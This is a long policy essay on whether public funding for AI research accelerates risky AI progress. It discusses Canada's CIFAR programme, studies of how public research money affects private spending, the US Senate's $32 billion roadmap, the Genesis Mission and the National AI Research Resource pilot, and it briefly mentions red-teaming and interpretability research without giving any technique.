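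Some small grants for basic research probably matter more than their size suggests. Once a method is published, many laboratories can use it at no further cost to the funder. A small sum can also change a lot when almost nobody else is funding the field, as with neural networks in 2004. Public bodies can also wait longer for results. Hinton told Robinson that money for curiosity-driven research had done far more to revolutionise AI than money aimed at quick industrial results. He is not a neutral judge of his own funding, but few companies in 2004 would have paid for a decade of work on an idea that most experts thought was wrong.

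Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, has a similar history in the United States. From the late 1970s the Air Force, and later the National Science Foundation, supported Andrew Barto's research at the University of Massachusetts. He and his student Richard Sutton worked out many of the field's basic methods in the 1980s. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo, trained partly by reinforcement learning, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason and to train chatbots on people's judgements of which answers are better. Safety researchers helped to develop the second technique, and it made chatbots much better products. An official reading Barto's grant applications could not have separated the safety benefit from the capability spillover.

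### Crowding in and crowding out

Whether public research money attracts private money is easier to measure than its other long-run effects. CIFAR looks like a case of this effect, known as crowding in. ISED found that CIFAR raised about two dollars from other sources for every federal dollar it received for its main programmes, and 69% of researchers surveyed said that belonging to CIFAR had noticeably helped them win other funds. When Toronto's Vector Institute, a centre for machine learning, opened in 2017, it had about C$110 million in public commitments and C$80 million from industry, by Hinton's figures. But as with the Chinese venture funds, some of the other funders might have paid anyway. Governments also tend to support fields that are already doing well, so public and private money can rise together even if neither causes the other.

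Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen tried to get round this problem in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, first circulated in 2019, using data on industries in many rich countries and on individual French firms. Defence research budgets change for reasons that have little to do with an industry's commercial prospects, such as the end of the Cold War or the attacks of September 2001. When a country's defence research budget rises, its aerospace industry gains much more than its food industry. By comparing industries more and less exposed to these changes, the economists could estimate the effect of the public money itself.

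They found that a 10% increase in public research money led to roughly 5% more private research spending in the same industry, an effect known as crowding in. Much of the extra spending went to hiring more research staff rather than just raising the pay of existing staff. They also found some evidence that public money in one country raised private research spending in the same industry abroad. If that holds for AI, a government that funds research to stay ahead of its rivals may also speed up those rivals.

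In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and colleagues estimated how many patents drug and biotechnology companies obtained as a result of grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Committees of scientists score the grant applications, and the NIH decides which to fund partly by how each ranks within its committee. An application can therefore win money when an equally good one in another committee loses, so some areas of research get more money by luck. Azoulay and colleagues used this luck to separate the effect of the money from the promise of the science. An extra $10 million led to about 2.3 more company patents, and around half of the patents concerned diseases other than the one the grant was for.

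Research grants often contribute to patents indirectly. In a separate study of NIH grants, Danielle Li, Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat (2017) found that about 10% of grants led directly to a patent, while about 30% produced an article that a later patent cited. Counting only the grant holders' own patents would miss a good part of the effect on industry.

Other economists have found crowding out. Scott Wallsten (2000) studied an American programme of research grants for small firms and concluded that the firms cut their own research spending by about a dollar for each dollar they received. Austan Goolsbee (1998) pointed out that most research money pays salaries and that a country can't quickly train more scientists, so some of any increase in funding goes to higher pay for the same people. He calculated that ignoring this could make research subsidies look 30% to 50% more effective than they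 are.

Economists usually treat crowding in as good news because taxpayers get more research for their money. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast should see it as bad news, at least when the private money goes into capabilities. In that case, a grant that only draws researchers away from a company would be less harmful than one that leads the company to hire more.

### Applying the estimates to AI in 2026

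The defence result may not apply directly to AI. If private spending in an industry is *P* and public research spending is *G*, the estimate implies that one extra public dollar brings in about 0.5 × *P*/*G* private dollars. That is $2.50 in an industry where companies spend five times as much as the government. In American AI in 2024, private investment was about 28 times federal research spending, so the same formula would give $14.

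I don't believe the $14. The private figure includes much more than research, and the leading companies have strong reasons to spend as much as they can. Their limits are chips, electricity and skilled people, and a university grant does little to ease the first two. The economists studied industries that relied more on public research money, and their data ends well before the deep learning boom.

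The formula also fails for 2004, in the opposite direction. Companies spent almost nothing on deep neural networks that year, so *P* and the predicted crowding in were both close to zero. Yet private spending eventually reached hundreds of billions of dollars. Studies that track public money for a few years in existing industries cannot measure the effect of a grant that helps create a new industry.

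The patent result is hard to apply to AI. Drug companies depend heavily on university biology and use patents to protect what they make from it. AI developers do much of their own basic research, and their ideas spread through papers, shared code and people changing jobs. A count of AI patents would miss much of this. Companies are also more secretive now, so they can still benefit from published university research while sharing less of what they learn from it.

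Competition for staff may also have changed the result. When Hinton prepared his slides on the Vector Institute, partly to argue for keeping talent in Toronto, new PhDs in deep learning could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in industry. Public grants that train more of them give companies more people to hire after a few years, while grants that pay experienced researchers to stay in universities leave companies with fewer, at least for a while. A single average for "public AI research money" would hide this difference, which a government can influence when it designs the grant.

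Another C$10 million for a popular topic, such as making language models reason better, would probably have little effect on the speed of AI progress now, because companies already pay many people to work on it. The same sum could matter much more for an approach that companies neglect, as they neglected neural networks in 2004. But the consequences of neglected approaches are also the hardest to predict, which is a problem for a government that wants differential progress. In 2004 critics usually said that neural networks would never work, so it would have been strange to reject the programme because they might work too well.

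### The people the grants trained

This history gives opponents of general research funding a lot of support. A public programme with no safety aims helped produce one of the most important advances in AI capabilities, and companies hired many of the people it had trained. Hinton told Robinson that former students and postdocs of his had become directors of AI research at Facebook, Apple and OpenAI. The opponents' claim that grants train people for capability work is hard to dispute here.

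Supporters can point to many of the same people. Hinton told Robinson that it would probably be quite a long time before anyone needed to worry about machines taking over, but in 2023 he left Google and began to warn publicly that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Bengio, who had stayed at a university, became one of the most prominent advocates of safety research. He and Hinton helped write a 2024 article in *Science* on managing extreme risks from AI. Sutskever, who signed this July's letter on pacing AI, now runs a company that says its only product will be safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

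Politicians have heard of researchers such as Hinton and Bengio, who also know how AI systems work. This makes a warning from Hinton harder to dismiss as ignorance or fear of new technology. Bengio is also a good example of the independent expert that supporters of government funding hope for.

But the warnings need the same counterfactual test as the inventions. If someone else had made deep learning work, that person might have become just as famous and just as worried, or might not have worried at all. Members of the programme have also disagreed about the danger. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival, and Ng has been sceptical too.

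Timing is a bigger problem for the supporters. The capability results came eight years after the programme began, and Hinton's public warnings came eleven years after that, when the companies were already spending billions and had strong reasons to continue. Some of the safety benefit did come eventually. According to Sandusky, many of the researchers whom Canada later recruited through its national AI strategy have taken up safety. If the programme's founders had set aside a tenth of its budget for studying what could go wrong, they would have had about C$100,000 a year for it, but in 2004 they would have struggled to find anyone to fund.

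## The United States: the $32 billion Senate proposal and the Genesis Mission

Canada's neural network programme cost about C$10 million over ten years. In 2021 an American commission asked for several thousand times that amount every year. By then AI was no longer a neglected field, and there were safety researchers to fund. Federal spending never came close to the target. The proposal is still a good test of the opponents' main fear, that such funding speeds up AI, because it is large enough for a rough estimate of the speedup it would have caused.

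### A target reached by doubling

The $32 billion figure comes from *Accelerating AI Innovation*, a chapter of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's 2021 final report. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the advisory body. The commissioners wanted the government to double its non-defence spending on AI research every year, from $1 billion in 2021 to $32 billion in fiscal 2026, the budget year that ended this September. Agencies had spent just under $1 billion in fiscal 2020.

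The commissioners justified the final level by comparing it with biomedical research, for which the NIH had $41 billion in 2020. Peterson (2021) pointed out that the target was well above the sums in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which Congress had just passed.

Competition with China was one of the main reasons for the proposal. The commissioners also thought American AI research had become too narrow, with fewer organisations in fewer regions working on fewer approaches, and companies' commercial plans favouring machine learning over everything else. They cited a count of 131 AI professors who left universities for industry between 2004 and 2018, and another 90 who kept only a part-time university post.

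These arguments concern national strength, not severe harm from AI. But like supporters of the safety claim, the commissioners wanted more experts outside industry and research agendas that companies do not set. Their wish for a variety of approaches is harder to judge, because a less fashionable approach might produce systems that are easier to understand and control than today's models, or it might advance AI capabilities as much as deep learning did.

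The schedule was probably unrealistic in any case. Training a doctoral researcher takes about five years, as long as the whole plan, so much of the early money would probably have gone into higher salaries, the effect Goolsbee described.

### What the senators asked for

In May 2024, three years after the commission's proposal, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published a "roadmap" for the Senate's committees. Its members were the Democrats Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, and Martin Heinrich, and the Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds. After holding nine forums with more than 150 experts, the senators urged Congress to reach the commission's $32 billion target as soon as possible, using emergency appropriations (money outside the normal yearly budget) to close the gap.

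News reports differed on the proposal's cost. Jalonick (2024), in *Senators urge $32 billion in emergency spending on AI*, reported at least $32 billion over three years. In their own text, the senators proposed at least $32 billion per year for non-defence work alone. According to Roll Call's *Schumer proposes $32 billion annual spending under AI road map*, Schumer expected Congress would have to spend about as much again on defence.

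The senators' list included plenty of general AI research, such as prize competitions for using AI to transform science or medicine, and work that combines AI with robotics. But some of the money was for things other than making AI more capable, including chip design and manufacturing, regional technology hubs, new materials, cybersecurity for local election offices, modern computers for government departments and overdue building work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

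For safety, the senators' list included research on transparency, explainability, privacy and security, and money for NIST to test AI systems and run the US AI Safety Institute, a government body for evaluating advanced models. Under defence, it included work on AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear threats. But the senators set no amount or minimum share for any of this, so Congress could have reached $32 billion by putting nearly all the new money into chips and robots.

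The senators were more tentative about rules than about spending, for which they set a specific target. They encouraged companies not to release systems that fall short of industry standards, and asked committees to work out when the law should require testing before release. They also asked committees to define AGI, estimate how likely and how dangerous it is, and decide when a system would be so powerful that the government should classify it, as it does nuclear weapons data. Few legislatures had raised these serious questions by 2024, but the senators left them all open.

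The blogger thezvi saw the same attitude in the introduction, where the senators promise both the benefits of AI and protection from its risks, and summed it up in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)* as "why not both?" Aiming for both is reasonable as long as the protection arrives at about the same time as the benefits.

### Objections to the roadmap

Technology companies mostly liked the plan, but campaign groups mostly did not. Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, collected statements from more than twenty people and organisations. Many critics complained that the senators offered a lot of money and hardly any rules. However, they worried about different harms, and only some of their objections bear on whether public research money makes advanced AI more dangerous.

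Civil-rights groups worried about systems already in use. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union cited tenant-screening software, which can attach someone else's criminal or eviction record to an applicant with a similar name. These errors harm Black and Latino people most. The senators had written only that "some have concerns" about such effects. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wanted a ban on algorithmic discrimination, tests for bias before and after deployment, and a right to an explanation.

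This objection would hold even if the $32 billion had no effect on the pace of AI, because a landlord using ten-year-old software can still wrongly reject a tenant. Better research might reduce such errors, but the groups argued that victims need legal rights, which a grant programme can't give them.

Other critics objected to where the money would go. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute feared that it would strengthen the companies that own the infrastructure. Barry Lynn, director of the Open Markets Institute, made a similar complaint in the institute's *Senator Schumer’s New AI Roadmap Falls Short*, saying he saw no guarantee that the dominant corporations wouldn't end up with the funds. A university group that wins a grant for large experiments often has to rent computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so these companies receive public money that was meant to make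 researchers independent of them. A publicly owned supercomputer avoids some of this, although the government still has to buy the chips from a supplier.

Groups concerned about catastrophe issued fewer statements, and these were less uniformly hostile. The harshest was from the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for laws against catastrophic risks from AI. In *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024), its director, Jason Green-Lowe, complained that after a year of listening sessions the roadmap "has no destination". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, was warmer. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), its president, Max Tegmark, applauded the senators for a step towards laws that would restrain an AI arms race, and was glad that they recognised the risks of AGI. A month later the institute published *Turning Vision into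 Action* (2024), a set of proposals for carrying out the roadmap. It has one chapter on testing advanced systems and another on supporting American AI innovation, so even an organisation this worried about AGI was prepared to discuss public support for the field.

Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, had the opposite complaint. He liked the investment in skills and talent but thought the senators had given too much attention to "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks", for instance by considering secrecy rules modelled on those for nuclear weapons.

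Mittelsteadt's reading is hard to reconcile with Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say*, which says the senators did not mention extinction risks. Their proposals don't use the word "extinction", but their introduction refers to "potential doomsday scenarios", and they devoted a passage to AGI. It would be fairer to say that they acknowledged catastrophic risk but postponed acting on it.

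*The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) reports that Schumer told critics he had never meant the roadmap to be legislation. He said committees would write the bills and he hoped to pass some before the end of the year. Kak and Myers West called the whole process a stalling tactic.

The criticism that the Senate proposal offered money without rules is strongest as a claim that the money would come first. Congress funds research every year through experienced committees and can usually find a majority for more science spending. Rules for AI developers would need new law and new expertise, over the opposition of a well-funded industry. A plan that leaves both to the ordinary legislative process will therefore tend to deliver the money first. In this case Congress provided neither the $32 billion nor a general law on testing powerful models, so nobody can blame the missing rules on the spending.

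Several critics on both sides also wanted a legal duty to test AI systems before release. That duty could cover both systems that discriminate against tenants and systems that help people build biological weapons, with different tests for each. Civil-rights groups and people worried about catastrophe had more reason to cooperate on this than their statements suggest.

### What the agencies received

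In *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts federal funding for non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025. That is about a fifth of the $16 billion required by the commission's doubling schedule.

The figure agrees with the latest official tables, in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the source of the NITRD totals given earlier. Subtracting the Pentagon's share from the $4.2 billion for fiscal 2025 leaves $3.34 billion. The council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) also gives $3.3 billion for that year, but this is the amount the Biden administration requested, and it includes about $0.7 billion for defence.

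Funding did grow after 2020. If the agencies counted AI research the same way throughout, which is doubtful, it rose by about 27% a year. At that pace it would reach $32 billion around 2035. But the Trump administration asked for much less in fiscal 2026:

| Agency | Fiscal 2025, estimated ($ million) | Fiscal 2026, requested ($ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 1,265 | 748 | −41% |
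| National Science Foundation | 890 | 517 | −42% |
| Department of Energy, without its nuclear weapons agency | 560 | 449 | −20% |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | 86 | 82 | −4% |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 56 | 54 | −3% |
| Others outside the Pentagon | 481 | 337 | −30% |
| Total | 3,337 | 2,187 | −34% |

The NIH, a medical agency, accounts for more than a third of the 2025 total. Slightly over half of the total funds the AI portion of programmes with another main subject, such as managing large collections of data. Programmes mainly about AI received only about $1.6 billion outside the Pentagon. Much of what the government counts as AI research therefore has little to do with the systems that worry people, and cutting it would not slow their development much.

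The two agencies with the smallest percentage cuts do some of the work that matters most for safety. NIST develops standards and tests for AI. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, asked in its 2025 request for an extra $30 million to start building computing systems for red-teaming a wide range of AI models. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Not all the AI money at either agency goes to testing, but the proposed cuts fall much more heavily on university research than on the government's own evaluators.

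The White House has also asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation as a whole from $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. The foundation pays for a large share of American university research in computer science, so the cut would reduce both general AI research and safety research. It would also leave fewer academics who can check companies' claims about their models. People who oppose general research funding on safety grounds should object to losing safety research and independent checks, even if they welcome the rest of the cut.

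CSIS argues that government should pay for research with large public benefits and small returns for any single company, such as work on interpretability, cybersecurity and privacy. These are good examples, but they support funding safety research more than general AI research. Its other main argument is that public research attracts private spending, which would also speed up progress in AI capabilities.

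### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 President Trump launched a different kind of AI programme, the Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy, which leads it, plans to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories to AI models so that scientists can make discoveries faster. In March 2026 the department invited applications for $293 million in funding, and in July it announced more than $5 billion for 278 projects, an average of about $18 million each.

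If the $5 billion is spread over five years, as would be normal for this kind of research, it comes to about $1 billion a year, roughly offsetting the $1.15 billion cut in the table above. But a student who loses a university grant will not necessarily find a place in a national laboratory, and the laboratories can keep results secret where a university would publish them.

Most of Genesis is AI applied to science. Its priorities include nuclear energy, new materials, biotechnology, manufacturing and quantum computing. A model that predicts when the hot gas in a fusion reactor will become unstable is very useful to fusion researchers, but a frontier developer (one of the few companies that build the most capable models) would learn almost nothing from it.

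A smaller part of the programme advances AI itself. It includes AI agents that propose hypotheses, plan experiments and run them with little human help, which takes the same planning and coding skills as AI research. Software for training models on very large supercomputers could help any developer who obtains it. Better semiconductors, another priority, would lower the cost of all AI. The $5 billion total does not separate this work from the purely scientific projects, so any exact percentage would be a guess, but the list of priorities suggests that well over half of the money goes to the scientific projects.

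Applied work can be dangerous too. A model that designs useful proteins may also help someone design harmful ones, even without any progress in general AI. But government scientists who train large models can better judge what a company tells them about its own. Genesis probably builds more of this expertise within government than the Senate's plan would have, because it relies so heavily on government laboratories.

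### How many days of progress the money buys

Comparing the extra public money with how fast private investment is growing anyway gives a rough idea of how much sooner such spending brings dangerous AI.

American private investment in AI rose from about $109 billion in 2024, the figure CSIS uses, to $285.9 billion in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count. If *J* is the first of these amounts, *I* is the second and *E* is the extra public money, then at constant exponential growth:

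days gained = 365 × ln((*I* + *E*) / *I*) ÷ ln(*I* / *J*)

A full year of growth is ln(285.9 / 109) = 0.964, and the Senate's $32 billion would add ln(317.9 / 285.9) = 0.106. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.11 of a year, so total spending would reach any given level 40 days sooner than without the programme.

| Public money | Upper logarithm | Days |
|---|---|---|
| $32 billion, all of it new | 0.1061 | 40 gained |
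| $28.7 billion, the rise from $3.3 billion to $32 billion | 0.0957 | 36 gained |
| $5 billion, the Genesis projects if all paid in one year | 0.0173 | 7 gained |
| $3.3 billion, the 2025 level outside the Pentagon | 0.0115 | 4 gained |
| $1.15 billion, the cut requested for 2026 | 0.0040 | 1.5 lost |

The main result depends much more on the growth rate than on the exact starting figure. Using $110 billion for 2024 changes it by less than a day. Investment grew by a factor of 2.6 in 2025, which was exceptional. If it grew by 30% a year instead, the same $32 billion would be worth about 148 days, because companies would take longer to add that much themselves.

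The gains also do not accumulate from year to year. If private investment grew 2.6-fold again in 2026, it would reach about $750 billion, and another $32 billion would put the total only 16 days ahead. Adding the big technology companies' own spending to the private figure would probably shrink the gain further.

The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that all dollars are equally productive. Much of the private money does not pay for research, and a public dollar may pay for a mathematician or for the roof of a NIST laboratory. The $32 billion would be worth 284 days, or about nine months, if public dollars did ten times as much for capabilities as private ones, and 4 days if they did a tenth as much.

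For the next year or two, the lower half of that range is more plausible. University grants do little to relieve the shortage of chips and power, and many items on the senators' list have little to do with frontier AI. Over ten or twenty years, the higher figures become possible because one of the grants might pay for an idea as important as deep learning.

Forty days of investment growth is also not the same as 40 days of capability progress, because doubling the money does not usually double the results and a data centre takes a year or more to build. The estimate is most useful for ruling out extreme claims. At 2025 levels of investment, nobody should expect ordinary federal grants to bring AGI forward by years through their size alone, or billion-dollar cuts to delay it by a useful amount.

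The estimate also doesn't show whether the spending would have been good for safety. If the programme sped up capability progress by forty days, it would have had to speed up safety research by more than that to be a net benefit. This does not seem very hard with $32 billion in a field as small as safety research, but only if a fair amount of the money had gone there, and the senators had reserved none for it.

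### Whether faster progress is harmful at all

All of this assumes that getting powerful AI sooner is bad. AI Impacts has collected arguments that it may not be, and two of them apply directly to public research funding.

One argument for funding AI research is that faster progress now could make later progress more gradual. After a long pause in research, as after a later start for deep learning, the next good idea could run on much faster machines, and AI might go from harmless to dangerous within months. With steady research, people meet a series of slightly stronger systems and can learn from the failures of each. Legislators also tend to act on problems they have seen.

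The argument assumes that there is unused computing power. There was plenty at the time of the 2012 ImageNet contest, but there is much less today. The leading companies use nearly every advanced chip they can get, so public research has little unused capacity to take up. Their demand also leads chipmakers to expand, so faster progress now means more computing power later.

Research on methods can even cause the kind of jump that the funding is meant to prevent. If a university group published a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, every company with a data centre could suddenly train as if it had ten times the computing power. Smoothness is therefore a better argument for building and studying larger systems early than for funding better algorithms, which is much of what academic computer scientists work on.

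The other argument is that safety research is most useful shortly before dangerous systems arrive, when researchers can experiment on models that resemble them. In 2004 researchers would have had to guess what advanced AI would look like, and many would have guessed wrong. If early work has so little value, losing some of the time for it does little harm.

The effect of losing safety research time depends on when it is lost. Suppose dangerous AI is 60 months away, and a month of safety research in the final year is worth three earlier ones. The first 48 months are then worth 48 units and the last 12 are worth 36, for a total of 84. Losing three of the early months removes 3 units, less than 4% of the total, while losing three months from the final year removes 9, or about 11%.

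One reply is that late work depends on early work. People need years of training before they can use the final months well, and some research must be done in sequence because each step needs the result of the one before, however many teams are available. Early research on how to look inside small networks also gave later researchers a starting point for studying large ones.

A stronger reply is that the final period may have begun. The employees who signed the July letter on pacing AI think that companies may be close to automating AI research. If they are right, safety research is now near its most valuable, and losing a day in 2026 does more harm than losing one in 2006. The argument that makes the Canadian grants look harmless would then count against speeding up AI today. Much of the disagreement about speed is about when AGI will arrive, and someone who does not expect it before 2060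 can still accept the argument and support general research funding.

The commission wanted speed because of the race with China, and that race can also be used to make a safety argument. If public money moved American developers ahead by 40 days and Chinese developers by none, the Americans could spend those 40 days on extra testing and still keep their position. But agencies mostly fund research that anyone can read, including Chinese developers, so the lead would grow by less than 40 days. American companies are also racing each other, so a company that stops for 40 days to test its model may keep its lead over China but lose its customers to an American rival.

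Faster AI development leaves less time for making rules as well as for safety research. The senators held their first forum on 13 September 2023 and published the roadmap 245 days later, with nearly every decision about rules still to be made. By the estimate above, that is six times as long as the time the $32 billion would have saved AI developers. A critic mainly worried about running out of time therefore had more to gain from hurrying the committees than from blocking the money.

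## The National AI Research Resource: computing power for universities

Three of the four senators who asked for $32 billion a year have also sponsored a bill for the much cheaper National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The NAIRR gives American researchers and teachers free access to supercomputers and to some companies' AI models. They can use it for almost any kind of AI research, so it is a form of general funding. It may also provide the best practical argument that such funding improves safety, because people outside the companies cannot check AI systems they have no means to study.

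### What the pilot provides

A federal task force started work on the idea in 2020. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a pilot, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it in January 2024. The pilot continued after President Trump revoked Biden's order. By early 2026, 13 other federal agencies and 28 private partners were contributing, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*.

The government mainly contributes computing time. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) lists five supercomputers with 1,360 Nvidia H100-generation chips in total, the kind that companies were buying in bulk in 2024. Researchers can also apply for older chips and some experimental hardware. NAIRR's users share some of these machines with researchers who get time through ACCESS, another NSF programme.

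Companies donate cloud computing and access to their models. The Center for AI Policy's *A Potential Force-Multiplier for AI Research Investments* (2025) puts federal funding at $30 million, Nvidia's contribution at $30 million, Microsoft's at $20 million and OpenAI's at up to $1 million. Together, these three companies promised more than the government. Anthropic also offers its models. But by September 2025 Michael and Middelkoop were listing the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause", without giving a reason.

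Applicants describe their project in up to three pages. At least two reviewers read each proposal, and a committee with a representative from every supplier matches the successful ones to machines. The decision can take three months, although small trial requests take only two weeks. Projects last up to a year, and researchers must make their results public. Applicants who need only government machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the companies, which is sensible for anyone planning to look for flaws in those companies' models.

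### Funding and the CREATE AI Act

The pilot has continued past at least two expected end dates. Nathan Lambert, who works on language models at the non-profit Ai2, wrote in Interconnects' *Saving the National AI Research Resource & my AI policy outlook* that he expected it to end by 1 January 2025 unless Congress acted. GovExec (2026) gives a later expiry date of January 2026.

On 1 September 2026 NSF announced a permanent operations centre instead. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it with a partner in Texas, for $35 million over five years. Its staff will manage applications, train users and coordinate the suppliers. The award does not cover research or new hardware, according to Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The award comes to $7 million a year,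 about 1% of the $700 million or more that NSF invests in AI annually, according to its *Super Intelligence*. In August NSF also announced $100 million for regional computing hubs, which will work with the new centre.

Congress has not yet established NAIRR in law. The CREATE AI Act would do so permanently, and Senators Heinrich, Young, Rounds and Booker reintroduced the bill this year. According to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*, the resource would offer computing, datasets, training, structured access to AI models, and places to test AI systems in collaboration with NIST. A House version dates from 2025. The bill has support from industry groups and sponsors from both parties, but until a version becomes law, NAIRR depends on an agency whose budget the White House wants to cut by more than half.

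The sponsors support it for different reasons. Young talked mainly about competition with China, while Booker wanted to prevent a few large companies from shaping all AI research. Only Booker's reason is close to the safety argument.

### The gap in computing power

*Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, a Stanford policy brief (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024), reports that companies have over 1,000 times as much compute as universities and build models 50 times larger. The first figure fits the brief's list of publicly announced chip purchases. Princeton announced that it would buy 300 H100s in the same week that Meta announced 350,000, about 1,170 times as many.

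| Owner | H100-class chips | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton | 300 | Purchase announced in 2024 |
| Harvard | 384 | Purchase announced in 2023 |
| NAIRR's five machines | 1,360 | Total in 2025, shared with other programmes |
| Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | Over 10,000 | Available to academics in 2024 |
| xAI | 100,000 | One cluster for training models, 2024 |
| Meta | 350,000 | Purchase announced in 2024 |
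| Microsoft | 1.8 million | Planned total for the end of 2024 |

This is a rough measure. Companies use many of their chips to answer customers' questions, so the gap in research computing is probably smaller. But hundreds of people may share a university's chips. Klyman and colleagues report that academics with any access to compute typically have between one and eight graphics processors, while a researcher in industry may have thousands. Their figures are also two years old, and companies have spent heavily on data centres since.

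NAIRR helps individual groups more than the table suggests. According to Bruch, it supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, or roughly 360 a year. If the 1,360 chips served only them, and each project lasted a year, the average project would have nearly four chips running day and night. Other programmes use some of the chips' time, but a teacher running a short course needs far fewer than four chips, which leaves more for research. For a group that has only a few chips of its own, this could easily double its computing power.

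The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) has far too little computing power to build a frontier model. Meta reported using about 31 million H100 hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. NAIRR's chips would need more than two and a half years to do the same, even if they did nothing else.

But safety researchers often want to study an existing model, which takes far less computing power than training one. A model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) fills about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter takes one byte. A standard H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so thirteen can load the model and perhaps sixteen can run it. That is more than most academics have, but a shared machine can easily provide them. The researchers also need permission to examine the model's parameters. The thousandfold gap is therefore a poor measure of how well outsiders can check AI.

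### Which safety research needs large models

Some safety questions are about model size. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) examines whether larger models are harder to trick into ignoring their safety training. To answer that, researchers have to compare models of many sizes.

*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that interpretability also gets harder as models grow. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to reproduce a model's internal activity using only a few of its own features at a time, which pushes each feature towards representing one recognisable concept. A larger model has many more concepts to separate, so a method that works on a small model may miss something important in a large one.

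However, researchers can often invent such a method with little computing power. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the papers that made the technique popular, used small open models. A more recent paper, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), acknowledges computing from George Mason University and a grant from NSF. Neither paper acknowledges NAIRR, though the first was finished before the pilot began. Researchers need large machines most when they test whether an idea still works on models that people actually use.

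### Critics with no stake in a company

The 2023 team also depended on gifts from companies, a problem that public compute could solve. The cloud company CoreWeave supplied the team's computing power, and OpenAI gave it credits for using a model to interpret the features. There is no sign that either company influenced the results, but researchers who rely on such gifts have a reason to avoid offending the giver, even if nobody asks them to change what they write.

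*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined this dependence in twelve African AI evaluation projects. Some evaluators designed their own tests but did not control the compute, data, funding or model access they needed, and these evaluators were at most partly independent. The paper also looked at international tests by government AI safety institutes. In a 2025 test of AI agents, led by Singapore and Britain, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili, but there is no record of Kenya running a model itself.

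The result about independence follows partly from the definition, since Adan and colleagues define independence as requiring the ability to run and repeat tests. Their classification of support is still useful for judging NAIRR. They count a charity's grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but company credits as only partly so, because the company can take them back. By this standard, a year on a public supercomputer gives a critic much more security than donated cloud credits, and NAIRR offers both.

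Klyman and colleagues think well-equipped academics could also be more neutral advisers on AI policy, where large technology companies are among the best-funded lobbyists. This is plausible when the advice concerns a particular model, but less so when it concerns the science budget, from which academics stand to gain.

The number of such critics depends on how many experts stay outside the companies. Klyman and colleagues report that in 2011 new PhDs in AI were equally likely to go into universities and industry, but by 2020 nearly 70% chose industry. Some choose industry because they can run larger experiments there, and public compute might persuade a few of them to stay in universities. But pay matters too, and access to a supercomputer doesn't raise a professor's salary. The average American computer science professor earns $113,000 a year, compared with $335,000 for a research scientist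 at Meta. Meta is one of the best-paying companies, so this comparison overstates what most professors could earn by leaving. Nobody seems to have measured whether NAIRR has kept anyone in a university.

### What the projects have studied

No one seems to have published a count of how many NAIRR projects concern safety, reliability or interpretability, and how many concern capabilities or applications. NSF reports more than 800 research projects, and the pilot's rules require their titles and abstracts to appear on its website, so one person could probably sort them in a week or two.

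The closest available estimate is for NSF's ordinary grants. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* used a random sample of computer science awards from 2018 to 2022 and estimated that about 10% to 15% of AI funding went to "trustworthy AI". At the same rate, 80 to 120 of the 800 projects would qualify. But the category includes fairness and privacy as well as interpretability and robustness, so fewer would address severe risks.

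Safety research may have had a larger share of NAIRR at first, because the early rules favoured it. The first NAIRR Pilot call in 2024 gave priority to safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including testing, interpretability and defence against attacks. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) mentions winning projects on the safety and security of language models, but also on permafrost, aquatic science and farm pests.

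The priorities then changed. The University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* describes a later call whose list started with scientific discovery and open-source models for specific applications. By September 2025 officials had added interpretability, security and trust to the first of six focus areas, alongside scientific discovery. These changes show that a government can steer a computing programme towards safety at little cost, but that the next set of officials can easily steer it away again.

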